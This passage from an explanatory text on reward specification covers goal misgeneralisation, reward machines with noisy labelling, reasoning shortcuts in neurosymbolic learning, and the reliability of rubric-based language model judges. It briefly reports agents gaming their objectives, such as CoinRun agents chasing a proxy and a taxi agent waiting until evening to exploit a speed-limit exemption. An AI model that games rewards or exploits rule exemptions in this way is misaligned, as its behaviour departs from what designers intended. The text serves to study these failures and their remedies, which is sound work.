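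In goal misgeneralisation, a policy pursues something that coincided with the reward during training and keeps pursuing it after the two stop coinciding. In one demonstration, agents learned to play the video game CoinRun on levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the agents still ran to the right-hand end and often left the coin behind. A readable reward such as "1 point for the coin" would have described the training signal perfectly, but anyone who used it to predict what the agents would do after the coin moved would have been wrong.

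None of the experiments with rules described above was designed to look for this failure. When Ardon and colleagues moved their agent to grids with more yellow checkpoints, they kept the machine but retrained the policy for visiting them, so the results do not show what the old policy would have pursued. One of Alcaraz's taxis shows that behaviour can depend on details that no norm covers. The taxi saw the time only in blocks of five steps, so it could not tell exactly when stopping on the road would become legal. It took a step backwards instead of picking up its passenger, and lost 2 of a possible 79 points.

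Several checks could narrow the gap between what the program rewards and the goal the network learns. The most direct is to use the program after training to score the network's behavior on evenings that differ from the training ones in a single respect, such as having cups but no coasters, or coasters but no cups. A computer can quickly generate thousands of these variations, but they can expose a wrong goal only if somebody thinks of varying the right thing.

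Separate estimates for each priority level also help the designer find mistakes in what the network has learned. If the robot's estimate of future violations for snatching Gus's cup falls to zero when the coaster disappears, the network has tied the norm to the coaster, and the designer can see this before the robot breaks anything. A change in a single merged score would not reveal the cause, because the score could have changed for many reasons.

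Limiting what the policy can depend on is more drastic. If rules sort situations into groups, as in the work of Bankosegger and colleagues, an agent cannot learn to rely on coasters unless some rule uses them for the sorting. With six groups, the whole policy fits in a short table that anyone can read. But the agent also cannot learn anything useful that the designers left out. In environments small enough to model completely, a computer can test the finished policy against a formula, as Makarova and Abbas do, and the result holds for the network's actual choices in that model.

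Counting violations will not detect norm avoidance, because the evening taxi committed none. The designers would also need to record how often each exception applied and whether the agent's own actions had triggered it. That record would have shown that the taxi waited until evening and then used the exemption from the speed limit.

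## How do raw observations become facts the program can use?

A camera gives the robot pixels, but the program needs facts such as `on_table(cup)`. The labelling function translates the pixels into facts. In the definition used for reward machines, it takes a situation, an action and the situation that follows, and returns the set of facts that hold. A kitchen has no stored record of these facts, but most of the experiments described so far avoided this problem because they ran in software that does, such as a Pac-Man game that stores the ghosts' positions.

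Nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make a cup, so the labelling function is usually a neural network trained on examples. A reader can see in the program that `fragile` depends on `glass`, but the program doesn't define `glass`. The network's weights determine when that label applies, and they are as hard to read as those of a reward model.

### How labelling errors change a plan

Suppose a plan depends on five conditions and the network detects each correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, it detects all five correctly only $0.95^5$, or about 77%, of the time. With twenty conditions, the figure is 36%. Errors in a real kitchen often occur together, because bad light affects everything in view. Depending on how much the errors overlap, the network detects all five conditions correctly between 75% and 95% of the time.

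A single false label can reverse the robot's choice. Take the rule that glass is fragile unless tempered, and a cup made of ordinary glass. With broken things at level 2 and minutes at level 1, the penalties are:

| What the network reports | Fast plan | Careful plan | The robot works |
|---|---|---|---|
| `glass(cup)` | (1, 2) | (0, 9) | carefully |
| `glass(cup)` and, wrongly, `tempered(cup)` | (0, 2) | (0, 9) | fast |

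Every line of the program is correct, and anything the designer has proved about it still holds, but the cup breaks.

The search for the best plan makes such errors more likely to matter. Suppose there are twenty quick ways to clear the table, each of which would break a different glass object, and the network mislabels each object as tempered 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one plan looks harmless. Because the solver minimizes penalties, it would then pick a plan that breaks a mislabeled object.

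Networks usually output a probability, which somebody has to turn into a fact, often by treating anything above 50% as true. That cutoff contains a hidden preference. If the penalty is 100 points for a broken cup and 1 point for each minute, the careful plan's penalty is 9 points and the faster plan's expected penalty is $100p + 2$, where $p$ is the chance of a breakage. The careful plan is therefore better whenever $p$ exceeds 7%. If the penalty for a broken cup is only 10 points, $p$ has to exceed 70%. A 50% cutoff is right only if that penalty is 14 points. A reader of the program may never see the code that sets the cutoff.

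### Reward machines with unreliable sensors

Even a very accurate sensor can be wrong about a third of the time when it reports something rare. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent in an office with 108 squares, two of which have coffee machines. The agent's coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. If the agent visited every square once, the sensor would correctly report coffee about twice and falsely report it about once (1% of the other 106 squares), so a report of coffee is right only 65% of the time.

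Their system, Prob-IRM, learns a reward machine from such readings and trains a policy with it:

1. The agent records a probability for each event at each step, instead of a yes or no.
2. The system draws ten possible versions of each recorded run, including or omitting each event according to its probability.
3. ILASP looks for a short machine that accepts the successful runs and rejects the failed ones. Versions that turn up often carry larger penalties, so the learned machine can ignore unlikely ones.
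4. The policy trains with this machine. Since nobody knows for certain which state the machine should be in, the policy receives a probability for each state.
5. If the machine's predictions about how runs end are too often wrong, ILASP learns a new machine and policy training starts again.

Step 5 relies on the agent always knowing for certain whether it has succeeded or failed. In a household, somebody would have to check the table after each attempt.

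Parac and colleagues compared Prob-IRM with an older ILASP-based method that treats every label as correct, and with a network with its own memory but no reward machine. They tested them in the office and in a simulated pool of moving coloured balls. Only the sensors for the first events a task required were noisy, and after a detection the agent was 100%, 90% or 80% sure that the event had happened.

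| Task | Prob-IRM | Labels at face value | Network with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get coffee, then go to the office | solved | good only without noise | failed |
| Get coffee and mail, then go to the office | solved | good only without noise | failed |
| Visit A, B, C and D in order | solved, but worse at 80% | good only without noise | failed |
| Touch red, green and blue in order | solved | good only without noise | learned slowly |
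| Touch red before green, and blue at any time | solved | good only without noise | solved slowly |
| Touch red, green, blue and cyan in order | solved | failed even without noise | failed |

Prob-IRM mostly matched a policy trained with a correct handwritten reward machine, though it took longer. The noise was milder than "80%" suggests, because in the office with two coffee machines, a sensor whose reports of coffee are right 80% of the time must get about 99.5% of its individual readings right.

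Prob-IRM still has trouble with longer tasks. With detections at 80%, it did well on sequences of up to three places, began to struggle at four and did very badly at five, because runs without a labelling error become exponentially rarer as sequences get longer. On the four-place task at 80%, learning the machine took an average of 27% of the training time, compared with 0.2% without noise. When the researchers replaced the artificial sensors with trained classifiers, both the learned machine and the handwritten one fell short of the best performance.

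Two of the limitations they describe would matter to someone reading or relying on the learned machine. First, the system treats every reading as new evidence, so an agent that stays by what may be a coffee machine goes from 65% to 96% sure after two more readings, though it has learned nothing new. Second, if the office can be reached only through the coffee area, the learned machine may include only "go to the office" and leave out the coffee, because that shorter rule fits every run.

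### Training perception and rules together

Engineers can also train the labelling network and the rules as one system, so they don't have to label every fact in every picture. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) surveys such systems. In its main example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network estimates the probability of each from a camera image, but the training images are labelled only with whether the car should have stopped.

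An ordinary rule is either true or false, so a small change in the network's weights usually leaves the answer as it was, and training cannot tell which changes help. Differentiable logic replaces the rule with a smooth function. DeepProbLog, a language based on Prolog, uses probabilities. If the rules $K$ give exactly one answer for each combination of facts $c$, the probability of an answer $y$ for an image $x$ is

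$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{c\,:\,(c,\,y)\,\models\,K} P(c \mid x)$$

The program calculates the probability of an answer by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of facts that lead to it. Suppose the car should stop for a red light or a pedestrian, and the network gives them independent probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. The probability of "stop" is then $1 - 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.92$. If the car should have driven on, training adjusts the network to lower both estimates.

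Logic Tensor Networks use degrees of truth instead, and typically compute "and" by multiplying them. They avoid the sum over all combinations, but two ways of writing the same rule can give different results. For example, if "the cup is glass" is true to degree 0.9, "the cup is glass and the cup is glass" is true only to degree 0.81. A third method, the semantic loss, adds a penalty during training when the network's outputs break the rules, but the trained network produces its outputs without using the rules.

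In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, Wagner and Garcez (2024) propose using Logic Tensor Networks to inspect and correct a trained network. A user might use a logical query to check whether people with the same level of risk always get the same outcome. If they don't, the user can add that requirement as a rule and continue training.

### Right answers with the wrong meanings

The car can learn to stop at the right times without learning what a pedestrian is. Its rule is to stop for pedestrians and for red lights, so a network that reports both as red lights gets every training answer right. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, meaning that the network gives correct answers that comply with the rules but assigns the wrong meanings to its symbols.

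The fault becomes dangerous when somebody changes the rules. Suppose the designers add a rule that lets the car pass a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. During an emergency, a pedestrian steps into the road, the network reports a red light and no pedestrian, and the car drives on. Unlike the narrow definition of `owned`, this mistake does not appear in the program. It resembles the mistake of the robot that learned to be careful around coasters, except that here the confusion is in a predicate, and a reader is likely to trust the predicate's name.

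More data of the same kind may not help. There are eight combinations of green light, red light and pedestrian, and seven of them lead to "stop". When several combinations share an answer, a flexible enough network can get every answer right while its predictions of the individual facts are arbitrarily wrong.

Handwritten digits make a smaller example. A network sees two digits at a time and learns only from their sum. The training set has two pairs: 4 and 5, which make 9, and 3 and 2, which make 5. Both of these readings fit:

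| Digit in the image | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reading | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Shortcut | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Requiring the products as well (20 and 6) rules out this shortcut, because 3 × 6 is 18. But a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 still gets both sums and both products right, although Marconato and colleagues write that only the intended reading is left. Adding two more sums does leave only the intended reading. The sum 5 + 5 = 10 fixes the reading of 5 and therefore of 4, and 5 + 3 = 8 fixes the reading of 3 and therefore of 2.

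Reward machines have the same weakness when a network learns the labels from reward. In one task, an agent must reach a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before going to a door. The two objects have the same role, so the network can swap their labels without losing any reward. The swap does no harm until a new task requires only the gem and the agent fetches the pickaxe. Marconato and colleagues report that task formulas commonly used in reinforcement learning allow extremely many such shortcuts.

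### Remedies for shortcuts

The most direct remedy is to label the facts themselves in some of the images. This takes a lot of work, and in the worst case somebody has to label every combination of facts. Another method needs fewer labels. It gives the network a few labelled examples of each concept and has it classify new images by their similarity to these. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), one example per concept raised DeepProbLog's F1 score for recognising concepts from 4% to 96% on a digit task and from 25% to 94% on another standard test. However, the survey reports that neither remedy has removed every shortcut on real driving images.

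Designers can also add rules that treat the confused concepts differently. Suppose the household robot must work carefully if something on the table is glass or belongs to a guest. A network trained only on this rule could swap the two concepts. Training it at the same time on a rule that the robot must tell guests if their things are broken would help separate them, because that rule depends only on who owns the object.

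Some of this can be checked before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as the one between pedestrians and red lights. Its method, written in answer set programming, tests whether a set of rules allows only the intended meanings. Another tool estimates how many shortcuts a task has.

If some shortcuts remain, engineers can train five to ten networks that all give the right answers but differ as much as possible in how they reach them. If the networks agree about green lights but disagree about pedestrians, the training data don't determine what `pedestrian` means. Comparing the networks shows people which images to label first, but doesn't itself correct the concept.

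Wagner and Garcez expect that asking questions in logic and having a person check the answers will reduce the problem. The person also needs to look at images, because the answers rely on the same learned concepts. For example, if the network never detects a pedestrian, "the car stops for every pedestrian" comes out true.

### What do hybrid systems lose?

Critics say that joining ILP to a neural network loses most of ILP's safety advantages. How much is lost depends on where the network goes:

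| Design | Do readable rules make the decision? | What does a proof about the rules cover? | What happens after an edit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separately trained network supplies facts and a program plans | yes | the plan, if the facts are right | the next plan follows the new rule |
| Perception trains through the rules, which then decide each answer | yes | the answer, if the symbols mean what they should | the next answer follows the new rule, but a shortcut may surface |
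| The rules only add a penalty during training | no | nothing the network does later | nothing, until somebody retrains the network |
| The system learns concepts and rules together | yes | the answer, in terms that may have no clear meaning | the next answer changes, perhaps not as intended |

The criticism is too strong for the first design. People can still read and edit the program and prove things about it, and they can test the labelling network separately, for example by counting how often it misses glass in a thousand photographs. But they lose the guarantee about the cup itself. A normative supervisor has the same limitation, since it cannot veto snatching a cup that the network has missed.

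The criticism fits the third design well. The semantic loss guarantees compliance only if the network's violations fall to exactly zero in training, and even then the guarantee may not hold for new images. The fourth design can go wrong in more ways than the second, because a wrong concept and a wrong rule can cancel each other out. Labelling the concepts helps less here, because the system may still learn the wrong rules.

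### Language models as labellers

When an agent produces text, a language model can act as the labelling function. Designers write a criterion in ordinary language, and the model labels each response as meeting it or not. A program can then use concepts such as tact or helpfulness without defining them.

OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) uses this approach. It splits a safety policy into yes-or-no propositions, which a language model judges, and uses handwritten rules to define which combinations are desirable. In a simplified example for requests that the model should refuse, a short apology with a statement of inability scores 7. Each undesirable quality, such as judgemental language, takes off a point, and a refusal that contains forbidden content scores 1. The researchers fitted a safety reward to such rankings and combined it with a separate reward for helpfulness.

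Newer work often uses rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria written for a particular prompt. If $c_r$ is 1 when a response meets criterion $r$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_r$ is the weight, the reward is

$$S = \frac{\sum_r w_r c_r}{\sum_r \max(w_r, 0)}$$

This works like a set of weak constraints at a single priority level. Suppose the robot writes Gus a note about his broken cup. Admitting the breakage is worth 5, offering a replacement is worth 3, and blaming Gus is worth −4, so the maximum is 8. A note that admits the breakage but blames Gus scores (5 − 4) / 8, or 0.125. If the judge overlooks the blame, the same note scores 5 / 8, or 0.625.

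*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses a rubric with 329 items and fits the items' weights to rankings of responses, so anyone can read how much each item counts. For two of the three models tested, the resulting reward agreed with established neural reward models about as often as those reward models agreed with each other. However, the model being trained both scored the items and ranked the responses, so a bias that affected both would not show up as a poor fit.

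### How reliable are the judges?

A language model judge can give different verdicts on the same response. In *RAR²*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a model judge each criterion five times per response. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, criteria with unstable verdicts made up more than 40% of the training signal. Verdicts were steadier when the judge always chose its most probable next word, but they were also less accurate, with more than 15% lower agreement with experts than when the judge reasoned at length.

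*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found much less instability. When a judge assessed each of ten fixed solutions ten times, its verdicts agreed at a rate of 0.983. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because it counts matching verdicts rather than unstable criteria. Steps in a solution may also be easier to judge than medical advice.

Repeated verdicts help separate real differences from noise. Suppose a judge decides whether each of four notes admits the breakage, and the verdicts are yes, no, yes and no. Two of the notes may admit it, or the verdicts may be no better than coin tosses. With five verdicts per note, real differences give mostly consistent answers for each note, while coin tosses give a mixture for all four. Yin and colleagues keep a criterion if real differences are likely enough to account for at least half of the variation in the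 averaged verdicts.

With each of four judges, this filter raised agreement between the training signal and human experts by 11 to 26 points, to over 95%. Across five test sets, models trained with it scored 3 to 4 points higher on average than models trained on all the criteria. But the filter also makes the rubric people read differ more from what training rewards. If the judge cannot apply "doesn't blame the guest" consistently, the line stays in the rubric but no longer affects the reward. Yin and colleagues let designers protect important criteria from removal, though the verdicts on those criteria remain noisy.

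The choice of judge matters too. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same model with five different judges and found that its scores varied substantially. Averaging the judges did no better than using the best one, but giving more weight to confident judges and leaving out responses on which the judges strongly disagreed did better than any single judge. *QUBRIC* (2026) finds that some judges are systematically more lenient than others, and that open-ended questions are harder to grade consistently.

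*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how, when a judge assesses several criteria together, its verdict on one can depend on which others are in the list, even if the response is the same. A designer who adds a line about politeness may therefore also change the verdicts on honesty. In a logic program, adding a weak constraint doesn't change the meaning of the existing ones. Judging each criterion in a separate call would restore that independence, but a rubric with 329 items would need 329 calls for every response, or 1,645 if each item is judged five times.
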